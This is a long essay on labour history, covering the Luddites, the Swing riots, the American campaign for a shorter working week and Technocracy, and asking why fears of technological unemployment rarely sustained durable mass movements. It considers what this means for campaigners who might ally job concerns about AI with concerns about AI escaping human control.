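# Why fears of technological unemployment rarely became durable mass movements, and what that means for coalitions on AI

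## What technological unemployment is, and what counts as a durable mass movement

Technological unemployment is joblessness that occurs when labour-saving methods spread faster than new work appears for the people they replace. Fear of it is at least as old as the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to take over spinning, weaving and threshing in Britain. The fear returned in the Depression of the 1930s, again around 1960 as electronic controls reached factories and offices, and now with artificial intelligence (AI). Workers have responded by smashing machines, going on strike and bargaining over terms. Very few of their protests lasted for years or drew in people whose jobs were safe.

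The reasons matter to anyone trying to organise people around AI today. Unions and other campaigners fear for jobs, pay and control at work. A separate group fears that AI will escape human control and cause mass death or human extinction. Some people in each camp would like to campaign together, and their coalition would rely on the jobs issue to attract large numbers, though that issue has rarely produced a lasting mass following by itself.

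### Technological unemployment and displacement

The usual definition of technological unemployment comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he warned of a "new disease", unemployment that appears when the discovery of ways to save labour outruns "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Under this definition, technological unemployment depends on how quickly new uses for labour appear relative to labour-saving methods, so even a modest wave of machines can cause it and a large one need not.

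Keynes first presented the essay to small societies in 1928 and reworked it in 1930. It is optimistic, even though the Depression was setting in by then. He called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment", without saying how long it might last. He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, and thought people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

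Displacement, a narrower term than technological unemployment, is the loss of particular jobs to a machine or program, whether or not total employment falls. American telephone operators show the difference. In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, brought in dial telephones and mechanical switching city by city, until they covered more than half of the national network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the staggered dates to compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the switch were less likely to be working at all than operators in cities without the new equipment, and those who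 did work were more often in lower-paid occupations. But the next cohorts of young women found jobs at the same rate as before, many as secretaries or in food service.

So the operators went through severe displacement, while young women as a group saw little technological unemployment. A US federal commission made a similar distinction in 1966, writing that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" (reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist). This makes a movement harder to build, because a woman who would have become an operator in 1935 but became a typist instead never had a job to lose. Only the existing operators had a clear grievance, and their group got no new recruits.

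### Why new work appears, and why it can come late

Economists have long answered the fear of machines by arguing that machines also create work, an effect often called compensation. Suppose a machine cuts the cost of making cloth. If the price falls, people may buy so much more cloth that the trade needs as many workers as before, or they may spend the savings on something else, which employs other people. The machines need mechanics, and their factories need supervisors and accountants. Inventors also create new products, which employ people in new occupations. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, give most weight to new products and point out that economists of the time essentially missed them. For example, a weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, a job no one in 1810 could have foreseen.

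Most current US employment is in job specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which compared successive editions of the index of job titles used by US census clerks from 1930 to 2018. The paper also matched the text of US patents to occupations. It counted patents as automation if they resembled the tasks workers perform, such as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing, and as augmentation if they resembled what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 patent for repairing fingernails. New job titles followed augmentation patents but not automation patents, which reduced employment in the occupations they affected.

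That result weakens the reassuring version of the compensation argument. The new work came from other inventions and from rising demand, and nothing guarantees that these will keep pace with the machines that take the old work. Autor and colleagues also find that automation has eroded demand for labour more strongly since 1980, with no matching rise in the effects that increase demand, though they caution that their measures are too rough to settle the point. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since then it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser degree, low-paid services, neither of which is an obvious move for a displaced machinist.

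The delay can be very long. Mokyr and colleagues judge that the Industrial Revolution never caused large-scale technological unemployment, but that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the higher productivity. One estimate they cite has British wages rising by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. After 1815, factories quite rapidly drove out of business the handloom weavers and framework knitters, who had worked in their own small workshops. Mokyr and colleagues call this transition "by and large a one-generation affair", which is a fair summary of the economic history but would have been little comfort to the workers who lived through it.

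Economists at the time were less certain than the compensation argument suggests. David Ricardo had thought machinery a general good, but in 1821 he wrote that it was often "very injurious" to labourers, because money that employers spent on machines was no longer available for wages. He expected higher saving to repair the damage in the long run. Sir James Steuart had argued in 1767 that machines would put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and Keynes later made a similar point about speed.

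The argument has a weak point that concerns AI directly. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the early fears did not come true mainly because machines could replace only a limited number of human activities. The machines replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or reason. Writing in 2015, Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that future machines would do such things and that this time would be different. They still expected most workers to keep useful tasks because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it is more efficient to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that those tasks will pay well, however, and they thought some workers' wages might need topping up from public funds.

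### Why a shared grievance does not organise people

Thousands of handloom weavers had every reason to object in 1820, but a shared grievance does not necessarily lead people to act together. The economist Mancur Olson explained this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A benefit won for a whole group goes to all its members, including those who did nothing to win it. If a trade keeps a machine out of its district, the man who stayed at home keeps his job just as the man who marched does. Each member therefore does best by letting others do the work, and if all of them reason this way, nobody does it.

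Suppose a contribution costs one member *c* and brings the group a total benefit *B*, which *n* identical members share equally. The contributor's net return is *B/n* − *c*. If the total benefit is £100, the contributor receives £10 in a group of ten but a hundredth of a penny in a group of a million. The cost does not shrink in the same way. In Britain, where machine-breaking became a capital crime in 1769, it could include execution.

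Olson saw two ways to get members of a group to contribute. The group can be small enough for each member's effort to matter, or it can reward or penalise individuals according to whether they contribute. Unions penalise people who don't contribute through the picket line and the closed shop, a rule that makes union membership a condition of employment. People who have lost their jobs have neither. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) observed that the unemployed share an interest but are "nowhere organized for collective action", since they have no job to make conditional on membership and no workplace where they would naturally meet. If that is right, technological unemployment removes people from the setting where they could most easily organise against it.

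Olson's theory cannot be the whole explanation, because large movements exist and many of their members gain nothing personally. Olson himself thought it of little use for studying religious and philanthropic groups. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) asked where movements get their money, labour and organisation. They assumed that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, so grievances alone cannot explain why one appears. Their example is Medicare, the US health insurance programme for the elderly. Old people needed help with medical bills, but they formed lobbying groups only after a bill was before Congress, and a body created by the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, did the organising. McCarthy and Zald also stress supporters who do not stand to benefit, such as the white northerners who joined the civil rights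 campaign in the South. They drew mostly on American organisations of the left, so their claims may apply less well elsewhere.

Even organisers with money have to explain to people what is wrong. Sociologists call this framing, and Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide it into three tasks: identifying the problem and who is to blame, proposing what to do about it, and giving people a reason to act. Assigning blame is often difficult. In one survey they cite, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their situation but directed their anger at the Dutch government. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, peace groups quarrelled bitterly over whether the main cause was runaway technology, the arms industry, capitalism, one of the superpowers or something else. Disarmament activists who emphasised how severe and urgent the danger was also weakened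 their own belief that protest could work, so they had to appeal to duty instead.

A worker who loses a job in a slump cannot easily tell whether the cause was a machine, a foreign competitor or weak demand, and experts have often disagreed. Mokyr and colleagues contrast two American economists of the Depression. In 1935, Ewan Clague expected displacement to keep outpacing job creation. Four years later, Edna Lonigan of the Department of Labor wrote that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system. Of the two accounts, only Clague's gives people a reason to want something done about machines.

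### Three tests of durability

Scholars have no agreed definition of a social movement. McCarthy and Zald use a very wide one, a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favours some change in society, and they allow that a movement may have no organised groups at all. On that definition a general dread of automation is already a movement. For comparing protests about machines a narrower working definition is more useful. A durable mass movement, in the sense used from here on, is organised collective action that passes three tests:

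- Organised activity continues for at least five years.
- Recruits come from beyond the trades that the machines directly hit.
- The demand about machines survives the first concession.

Five years is an arbitrary line, but it is long enough to outlast most strikes and recessions. The test of recruits separates a movement from a trade defending itself. The test of concessions is needed because employers and governments usually offer something, such as higher pay or retraining. Protesters who take the offer and drop their demands about the machine have made a bargain, which may be a very good one, but they fail the test. The tests are demanding but can be met. The civil rights movement had several national organisations and many supporters who were not black, and it went on to campaign for voting rights after winning the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

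A widely held fear does not count as a durable mass movement if nobody has organised around it. In February 1961 *Time* magazine reported on "The Automation Jobless" and quoted an expert who ranked automation as the nation's second most important problem, after peace. *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 85 per cent of Americans in a 2017 Pew survey favoured restricting robots to hazardous work. Such a common opinion would help an organiser, but it does not show that a movement exists.

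Two protests by lamplighters, described in the same article by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, fail all three tests. On 24 April 1907 the lamplighters of New York went on strike and left 25,000 gaslights unlit, as electric light was beginning to make their trade obsolete. In Verviers, in Belgium, lamplighters smashed the new electric lamps when the town announced the change. The New York protest was a strike, in which workers withhold labour that an employer still needs, while the one in Verviers was closer to a riot, which needs no membership or continuing organisation. Frey describes no recruits from other trades in either place and no campaign that outlived the protest, and within a generation or so there were few lamplighters left to carry one on.

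China's craft guilds, the *gongsuo*, are harder to classify. Frey reports that they kept control of their crafts through the nineteenth century and had little interest in mechanising. When a company formed in 1876 to run a steam cotton mill in Shanghai, the guilds opposed it so fiercely that local officials refused to support the company. The guilds easily pass the five-year test. They probably also pass the test of concessions, since officials gave way and the guilds went on resisting machinery. But a guild represents one trade, and its control over who may practise that trade is the sort of individual penalty that Olson thought large groups need. Without evidence that outsiders joined in, the guilds count as a durable interest group rather than a mass movement. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 to 1816, are also a borderline case, because they only just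 reach five years.

A protest can fail the tests and still succeed. The Shanghai guilds got their way without a mass following, and Mokyr and colleagues count the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, in which English farm labourers attacked threshing machines, among the few cases where political action slowed mechanisation. Jenkins (1983), reviewing research on movements, accepted that disruption can bring success and that people can mount it without formal organisation. A short protest can win a delay or better compensation for lost jobs. But it cannot easily keep a demand about technology in front of governments year after year, as campaigners who want lasting limits on AI would need to do.

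## Losses confined to a few trades: the Luddites and the Swing riots

A common explanation of why protests against machines fade is that each machine hurts only a few people. A shearing frame ruins the men who finish cloth by hand, while everyone else can expect cheaper coats. Some of those who lose work find other jobs, and the state suppresses the riots. Britain's two largest waves of machine-breaking, the Luddite attacks of 1811 to 1816 and the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, are a good test of this explanation because the number of people at risk differed so much. The Luddites came from a few textile trades, while the Swing rioters were mostly farm labourers, the largest group of workers in most English counties.

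### What the Luddites wanted

Luddism began in early 1811 among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire. They made stockings on hand-worked frames, often in villages, and often rented the frames from merchants called hosiers. In early 1812 Luddism spread to Yorkshire, where croppers, the skilled men who sheared the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the power loom.

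The knitters did not object to frames in general, which their trade had used for two centuries. According to Griffin's review of the research, *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the protests began when knitters broke into workshops in the village of Arnold, took wires out of the frames and left them in churches, to be returned once the hosiers met their demands. They wanted fair piece rates, wages in cash instead of goods, properly apprenticed workers, and an end to the wide frames that produced cheap, inferior stockings. When the hosiers refused, a crowd destroyed about 60 frames in one night. A public meeting then resolved to restore the old piece rates, and the attacks mostly died down until the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers brought in wide frames, which let them replace men with cheaper female labour. In November a band lost one man to gunfire while forcing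 its way into a hosier's house at Bulwell, where it smashed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone.

In *The machine breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm called this sort of wrecking "collective bargaining by riot". The technique was already old. West Country weavers who destroyed looms and cloth in 1726 and 1727 got a collective agreement that Parliament approved, and Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable pay rise. Hobsbawm argued that an ordinary strike by knitters was easy to break because they worked in scattered villages, had no strike fund and mostly did not own their frames. Smashing a frame stopped work whether or not the man who used it supported the strike, so he could not free ride, in Olson's terms, by continuing to earn while others fought.

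If Hobsbawm is right, many Luddites were never trying to stop a technology and could reasonably settle for a wage deal. His account fits the Midlands better than the north, where the Yorkshire croppers did want the shearing frame gone. In about a fortnight in the spring of 1812, they destroyed most frames around Leeds outside the largest mills or frightened the owners into disabling them. Hobsbawm treats this as a separate kind of wrecking and thinks it was rarer than legend suggests. He argues that cloth shearers kept it up longer than other workers because they were skilled, well organised and still controlled much of the hiring in their trade after machines had begun to arrive. Olson's theory of small groups would predict this.

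### Did the winners outnumber the losers?

*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, points to how few people were Luddites. Britain employed as many as a million people in textiles at the time, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, and most bands had fewer than a dozen members. The leaders were elite workers who had served seven-year apprenticeships. Unskilled workers had never had that protection, and most of the population stood to gain from cheaper cloth. Parliament passed measures against the Luddites by overwhelming majorities, and Lord Byron was among the few who objected.

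The number of active Luddites is a poor guide to how many people agreed with them, since men risked their lives by joining. Local officials and leading hosiers in Nottingham put up a £2,000 fund for informers. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in the county denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. He describes sympathy for machine-breakers throughout the population, including among manufacturers who feared larger rivals. Coal miners in Lancashire joined in, though looms did not threaten their jobs. Before the attacks began, textile workers had sent Parliament mass petitions to protect their trades, one supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures. Votes in Parliament are also weak evidence of public opinion, because at most three per cent of the English population could vote, as Aidt and Franck (2015) point out in *Democratization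 under the threat of revolution*.

It is also unclear whether most people saw themselves as winners in 1812. Food was expensive, trade was slow, and Mokyr and colleagues found that wages took decades to reflect the new productivity. The argument is easier to defend if it claims only that most people were indifferent. A baker in Leeds might have wished the croppers well and still had no reason to risk hanging over a shearing frame.

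Timing also limited how many workers resisted. Hobsbawm observes that owners tended to install machines in good years, when work was easy to find and few people wanted to resist. By the time a slump came, owners had recruited new workers to run the machines, and the old workers, now outside, could not stop production. In the late 1760s, crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first spinning jennies, which let one person spin many threads at once. According to Griffin, resistance there also soon gave way to grudging acceptance, because the growing cotton trade hired the people it had displaced.

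### Repression and the politics of Luddism

The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. Destroying a mill had been a capital crime since 1769, but the maximum penalty for breaking a stocking frame was fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony until an emergency Act of 1812 raised it to death.

Repression had uneven results. In Nottinghamshire, frame-breaking went on into March 1812 despite the soldiers and the new law. Repression did more to stop the Luddites in the north, though Griffin gives equal weight to the failure of direct action against the big mills. At Rawfolds in April 1812, soldiers and the owner's men beat off an attack on William Cartwright's mill, and two Luddites died. Croppers later murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, and the campaign turned from breaking machines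 to raiding houses for weapons. Isolated attacks continued until 1816.

The law had also made peaceful organisation harder before the Luddite attacks began. An Act of 1799 prohibited trade unions and collective bargaining, and Macmillan's textbook *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* calls the resulting turn to direct action "hardly surprising". Workers did organise illegally, as the Wiltshire cloth workers had in 1802, but the need for secrecy made it hard to recruit people they did not know.

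In *The Making of the English Working Class*, E. P. Thompson (1963) rejected the view that the Luddites were a few trades fighting for themselves. He saw Luddism as a "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when Parliament stopped protecting workers by law and left them to the market. In 1809, for example, it had repealed the rule that woollen trades could employ only apprenticed workers. Around Manchester, Thompson found artisans' unions, secret committees of weavers, followers of the radical writer Thomas Paine and Irish migrants all active at once. His book moves from the Luddites to the Hampden Clubs, which campaigned for parliamentary reform, and to Peterloo, where cavalry charged a reform meeting in Manchester in 1819.

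Reports of secret oaths and military drilling in Yorkshire and Lancashire support Thompson's view. The evidence that the regions acted together is thinner. It includes a letter, obtained by a magistrate's spy, from the "secretary to General Ludd senior" in Nottingham to a junior General Ludd in Huddersfield. But if Thompson is right that Luddism fed into the campaign for the vote, the people involved carried on without their demand about machines. The movement became broader and more durable by turning to a demand that croppers, weavers and shopkeepers shared.

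### The Swing riots and the test by soil

Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husks with a flail, a stick swung overhead. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. Women and boys did much of the remaining work. Farmers bought more threshing machines after 1810 as the machines became cheaper and more reliable.

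In late August 1830 a gang of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers began breaking threshing machines in the Elham Valley in Kent. The court could have transported the first men it tried for seven years but gave them four days in gaol, and labourers elsewhere took the sentence as approval. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Many farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing". The crowds also demanded higher wages, better poor relief and lower tithes, so machines may not have been the main cause.

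Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared the chance of a Swing riot in parishes with and without threshing machines, using data on 9,674 parishes. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a machine, usually because a farm was for sale or a manufacturer was listing his customers. They added machines that appeared in official surveys of farming. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

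That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or the parishes with machines may have differed in some other way that made them restless. Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrument, meaning something that influenced where machines went but had no other connection with riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay in Britain held so much water that farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter land. Parishes on clay therefore had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood.

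The estimate comes from comparing parishes by soil. Allowing for population, occupations and distance from the first riots, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives the effect of a single machine, about 6.4 extra riots.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too large to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at that rate the recorded machines would account for more riots than took place. The newspapers probably missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised one in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine stands for several real ones, the effect of each real machine is much smaller. The result is better evidence that machines caused riots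 than of how many riots each machine caused.

Soil could also have affected unrest without involving machines. Wheat districts needed a large workforce for the harvest and might have had more idle men in winter even without machines. But Caprettini and Voth find that soil type did not predict unrest before 1830, and that it was unrelated to spending on the poor, population density or the share of land under cereals. In the working-paper version, Voth and Caprettini (2017, revised October 2019) calculated that these other influences would have to account for about three-quarters of the effect of soil before the estimated effect of machines lost statistical significance.

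### Leaving instead of rioting

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to decline by protesting, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. To test the role of exit, Caprettini and Voth measured each parish's distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres and split the sample at the median. In the nearer half, where a labourer could more easily move to a town and find work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half.

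Machines were more strongly linked to riots in parishes where landowners had enclosed more land, converting commons into private farms. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, and those who lost access depended almost entirely on wages.

Caprettini and Voth call both findings suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample and they had to rely on simple correlations. They also did not observe anyone moving. A parish near Manchester differs from one in rural Sussex in many ways besides the chance of a factory job, and the statistical controls capture only some of them. Still, the pattern matches what happened in Blackburn and Bolton. It also helps explain the anger in the south, where leaving was hard. Parishes had to support their own poor but owed nothing to outsiders, which discouraged labourers from moving even a short distance.

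### What the riots achieved

Many farmers raised wages during the riots and cut them soon afterwards. By 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were marching to complain that their parish had broken its agreement.

Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers' machine-breaking was the most effective of all, because the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Griffin agrees that in many districts they did not come back into general use until the early 1840s, and gives as one reason that farmers who tried to repair or replace them risked arson. Neither can say how much of this the labourers achieved by themselves, because some farmers had never liked the machines. At Hindon in Wiltshire, the magistrates' clerk reported farmers putting theirs out in the open for the crowd to destroy, and Lord Melbourne, the minister responsible for order, rebuked magistrates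 who had advised farmers to stop using them.

Statistical support for the slowdown is weaker than some summaries imply. In the abstract of their 2017 working paper, Caprettini and Voth wrote that technology adoption and patenting "slowed down for decades" in areas the riots had affected. In their October 2019 revision, they still reported that a parish at an average distance from the riots later adopted 42 per cent more labour-saving machines than one that had rioted, and was home to a third more inventors. By December 2019 they had dropped the claim from their next version, and it does not appear in the article they published in 2020, which gives no reason for the omission. The case for a delay in threshing therefore rests mainly on historians' reading of local records, and the wider claim about invention has no published support from Caprettini and Voth.

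The largest effect of the Swing riots may have been on who could vote. In March 1831 a bill to reform Parliament passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became in effect a referendum on the bill. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the change in the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of about 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no difference, and the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before most of them took place.

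Across England the reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. By Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the increase, and their other methods give larger estimates. They think voters who had seen the violence at first hand came to prefer a limited reform to the risk of revolution. The Great Reform Act of 1832 then raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the population to between 4 and 6 per cent. The reform benefited people with property but did not give the vote to the farm labourers whose riots had helped bring it about.

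### Why the labourers built nothing lasting

Caprettini and Voth's data cover unrest from 1830 to 1832. They can show where it broke out, but not why it never became a union or a national campaign. Aidt and Franck note that no union of farm labourers existed then to lead the riots. Explaining why no lasting movement formed takes other evidence, and the usual argument about losers and winners does not help much.

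The Swing riots did not last, even though threshing machines hurt many people and benefited few. Threshing was winter work for farm labourers, the most common kind of labourer in the country. According to Caprettini and Voth, the machines raised landowners' profits and cut labour's share of income. Small farmers could lose too, because only large farms could easily afford the machines. During an earlier outbreak in Norfolk, in 1822, a farmer named Goose bribed men to break one. Having few losers and many winners therefore cannot be the whole reason that protests about machines do not last.

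Repression is a more plausible explanation. The courts passed 252 death sentences, by Caprettini and Voth's figure, and the state carried out 19. It also transported 505 people to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania. But earlier hangings had not prevented further riots. The authorities executed seven men after riots in East Anglia in 1816, and labourers there broke threshing machines again in 1822 and 1830. Punishment ended each outbreak without removing the grievance. Repression may have done more damage when labourers tried to organise. James Frampton, the landlord who led the mounted volunteers against the Swing rioters in part of Dorset, later pursued the farm workers of Tolpuddle, who were transported in 1834 after forming a union.

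The riots were also local, which made quick results easier to get. Labourers confronted farmers they knew and bargained over wages and poor relief in their own parish, and Griffin finds no overall plan. Their grievance was seasonal too. Voth and Caprettini suggest in the working paper that the return of farm work in the spring of 1831 did much to calm the countryside, because labourers with fields to sow had less reason to protest about threshing.

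The protests in the Dever Valley in Hampshire lasted longer and had a stronger organisation than those in the surrounding counties. Griffin traces this to a "Musical and Radical Society" that met at Sutton Scotney and whose members were already working for political reform. As in Thompson's account of the Luddites, the political cause gave people a reason to keep meeting when there were no machines to break, which protesters elsewhere may have lacked.

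The unrest may also have faded partly because it succeeded. Some labourers went on burning barns and breaking machines for a time after the trials, but such attacks then became rare. Griffin attributes this to how few threshing machines were left.

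## Where the fear did feed a lasting movement: shorter working hours

The American campaign for a shorter working day is the strongest counterexample to the claim that fear of machines rarely feeds a durable mass movement. It ran, with gaps, from the 1820s to the 1940s and drew in both skilled men and factory women. In the early 1930s its leaders used the fear of machines as a main argument. Workers could always ask for a still shorter day, whereas the labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 had little to campaign for once the machines were gone.

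### From ten hours to five days

Philadelphia's carpenters struck for a ten-hour day in May 1791 and lost. The economic historian Robert Whaples dates the start of an extensive movement for shorter hours to the 1820s, when Philadelphia workers rallying for ten hours formed the country's first city-wide union, labour newspaper and workingmen's party. In 1835 the carpenters led America's first city-wide general strike, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Eight-Hour Day*. A decade later, women from the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, where the working week averaged about 74 hours, petitioned the state legislature to limit working hours.

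After the Civil War the goal became an eight-hour day. A wave of strikes in May 1886 shortened the week for about 200,000 workers, but a bomb at a rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square turned much of the public against the organisers. The American Federation of Labor (AFL) then tried to win the eight-hour day one trade at a time. It started with the carpenters and taxed other unions to pay for their strikes, and nearly 100,000 workers gained the eight-hour day in 1890. Other unions declined to go next, and the AFL gave up this approach but still sought the eight-hour day. In 1926, with that largely won, it was campaigning for a five-day week and committed itself to the "progressive shortening of the hours of labor", according to *Expansion of Leisure Time*, an encyclopedia article.

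On this record, the campaign for shorter hours easily passes the tests of lasting and of recruiting beyond one trade. In *Our Own Time* (1989), a history of the American working day, Roediger and Foner argue that hours were the labour movement's central issue in its most vigorous periods and united workers across craft, gender and ethnicity. The demand also survived many concessions, though it concerned working time, not machines.

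### Machines and the thirty-hour week

The Depression brought the fear of machines into the campaign for shorter hours. Bix (2000), in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, traces the American debate over technological unemployment from 1929 to 1981. Her chapter on labour is titled "No power on earth can stop improved machinery", and the AFL's president, William Green, took much the same view. Early in the Depression he told a congressional committee (*Unemployment in the United States*) that in the boot and shoe industry 100 machines did the work of 25,000 men. One member asked whether employers should hold back such machines until the displaced men could find other work. Green replied that labour "has not asked that that be dealt with at this time". When another member pressed him for a final solution to technological unemployment, he proposed cutting the working week, which union leaders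 had been "preaching for years".

At its Cincinnati convention in November 1932, the AFL called for an immediate six-hour day and five-day week with no cut in pay. Green said labour would get it by reason or "through force of some kind". Swabeck (1932), in *A.F.L. Convention Talks "Radical"*, a report in a Trotskyist newspaper, attributed the decision to fear, since some unions had nearly disappeared and their leaders needed to win back angry members. He expected that they would not fight for the measure. The Harvard Crimson's *Shorter Hours* (1932) acknowledged that the vote was overwhelming but called the policy "generally a poor idea".

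### The Black bill and its defeat

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a thirty-hour bill the same year. The AFL had drafted it, and Black hoped it would create six million jobs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thirty-Hour Week*. Because Congress had limited power over factories, the bill barred from interstate and foreign commerce any goods made in a plant where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. The Senate passed it 53 to 30 on 6 April 1933.

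The case for the bill assumed that the economy needs a fixed number of hours of work, so that cutting the week from forty hours to thirty would raise employment by a third. But if workers keep their weekly pay, an hour of labour costs the employer a third more, and the employer may buy fewer hours or more machines. If weekly pay falls instead, workers who already have jobs lose income. Writing in the same Trotskyist paper as Swabeck, Stamm (1933) objected in *30 Hour Bill Legalizes Stagger System* that the bill would last only two years and would open the way to wage cuts.

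Frances Perkins, the new Secretary of Labor, recalled in her Columbia University oral history that she first saw the bill as one of many offshoots of a "mathematical idea", the belief that working out the right figure was enough. She also objected that it ignored differences between industries, and remembered telling an audience that nobody had yet invented "a six hour cow". Franklin Roosevelt supported the bill at first. Whaples writes that Roosevelt backed away because it would have banned imports made by people who worked more than thirty hours a week, and because business persuaded him that the limit could be disastrous.

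Roosevelt offered the National Industrial Recovery Act instead. It let industries write codes on wages and hours, and its Section 7a guaranteed workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. The historian Hunnicutt, in *Work Without End* (1988), sees an implicit deal in which union leaders gave up the thirty-hour week in exchange for Section 7a. Whaples writes that most historians give other reasons for the Act's passage, and he faults Hunnicutt for relying more on what intellectuals said about hours than on workers and employers. The codes did little for the thirty-hour week. About half the employees they covered got a forty-hour week, and nearly 40 per cent worked longer.

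The AFL kept pressing for a thirty-hour week after the Act passed. In September 1933 Green announced that labour would go back to Congress for thirty hours unless the codes improved, according to *A 30-Hour Week*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the time, held by Papers Past. In 1935 the federation organised a nationwide campaign, and thousands of people came to a mass meeting in New York. But on 12 August that year, when a senator offered the thirty-hour bill as a substitute for part of another measure, the Senate rejected it by 61 votes to 23, according to the roll-call database Voteview.

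The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 gave the campaign a much smaller victory. It set a maximum week of 44 hours, later reduced to 40, with time and a half for overtime. Grossman's official history, *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, estimates that the industries it covered employed only about a fifth of the labour force. Black had sponsored the administration's first version in the Senate. Supporters still argued that shorter hours would create jobs for the unemployed, but by late 1937 the AFL, which had demanded a 30-hour week five years earlier, was lobbying for a bill that set 40. Green also wanted the law confined to low-paid workers without unions, partly because he and other labour leaders feared that a minimum wage might become a maximum. *Troubled passage* (Samuel, 2000) concludes that opposition within the labour movement delayed the Act.

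Hunnicutt interprets most of the New Deal, including public works, Social Security and the 1938 Act, as an effort to hold off the demand for a thirty-hour week. That is a lot to attribute to one demand. There is firmer evidence that the AFL kept asking for thirty hours for at least two years after its first concession, and for longer if the fight over the 1938 Act counts.

### Technocracy, a theory of machines without a demand

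Technocracy, a rival response to the same fear, blamed machines directly. It drew enormous attention and then collapsed. Its leader, Howard Scott, and a group of engineers ran an "Energy Survey of North America" from offices at Columbia University, and in June 1932 Scott reported some of its findings to the American Statistical Association. One finding, according to LittleSis' *Energy Survey of North America*, was that industrial employment had peaked in 1919 and had fallen since while output kept rising. Scott concluded that an economy run on prices could not cope with such productivity. He wanted engineers to run the country and replace money with certificates for a share of the energy it produced.

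Technocracy clubs sprang up across the United States in the winter of 1932 to 1933. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* puts their peak membership at perhaps a quarter of a million. On 13 January 1933 Scott explained his ideas on national radio from a New York hotel, in a speech the magazine calls a "grave mistake". He had also claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold, but the editor of the trade journal *Iron Age* found a 23-fold rise over fifty years, according to *Denouement*, Simon Fraser University's short history of the movement. Watkins, an economist at San José State University, says the sensation lasted about six months. Scott sought attention again in 1942, but mass interest did not return.

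Scott's personal failings probably hastened Technocracy's end, since a movement of experts can hardly survive errors in its calculations. The New Deal also contributed. Temple (1944), a hostile left-wing writer, thought it simply took the headlines away from Technocracy. But the New Deal also displaced the thirty-hour bill in Congress, and the AFL was still holding mass meetings for a thirty-hour week two years later. The AFL had unions, staff and dues, and it could bring its demand to an employer or a senator. Technocracy clubs offered a diagnosis and a plan for the whole economy, but nothing their members could win that year.

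### Why the demand for shorter hours lasted

The contrast suggests an explanation that runs as follows.

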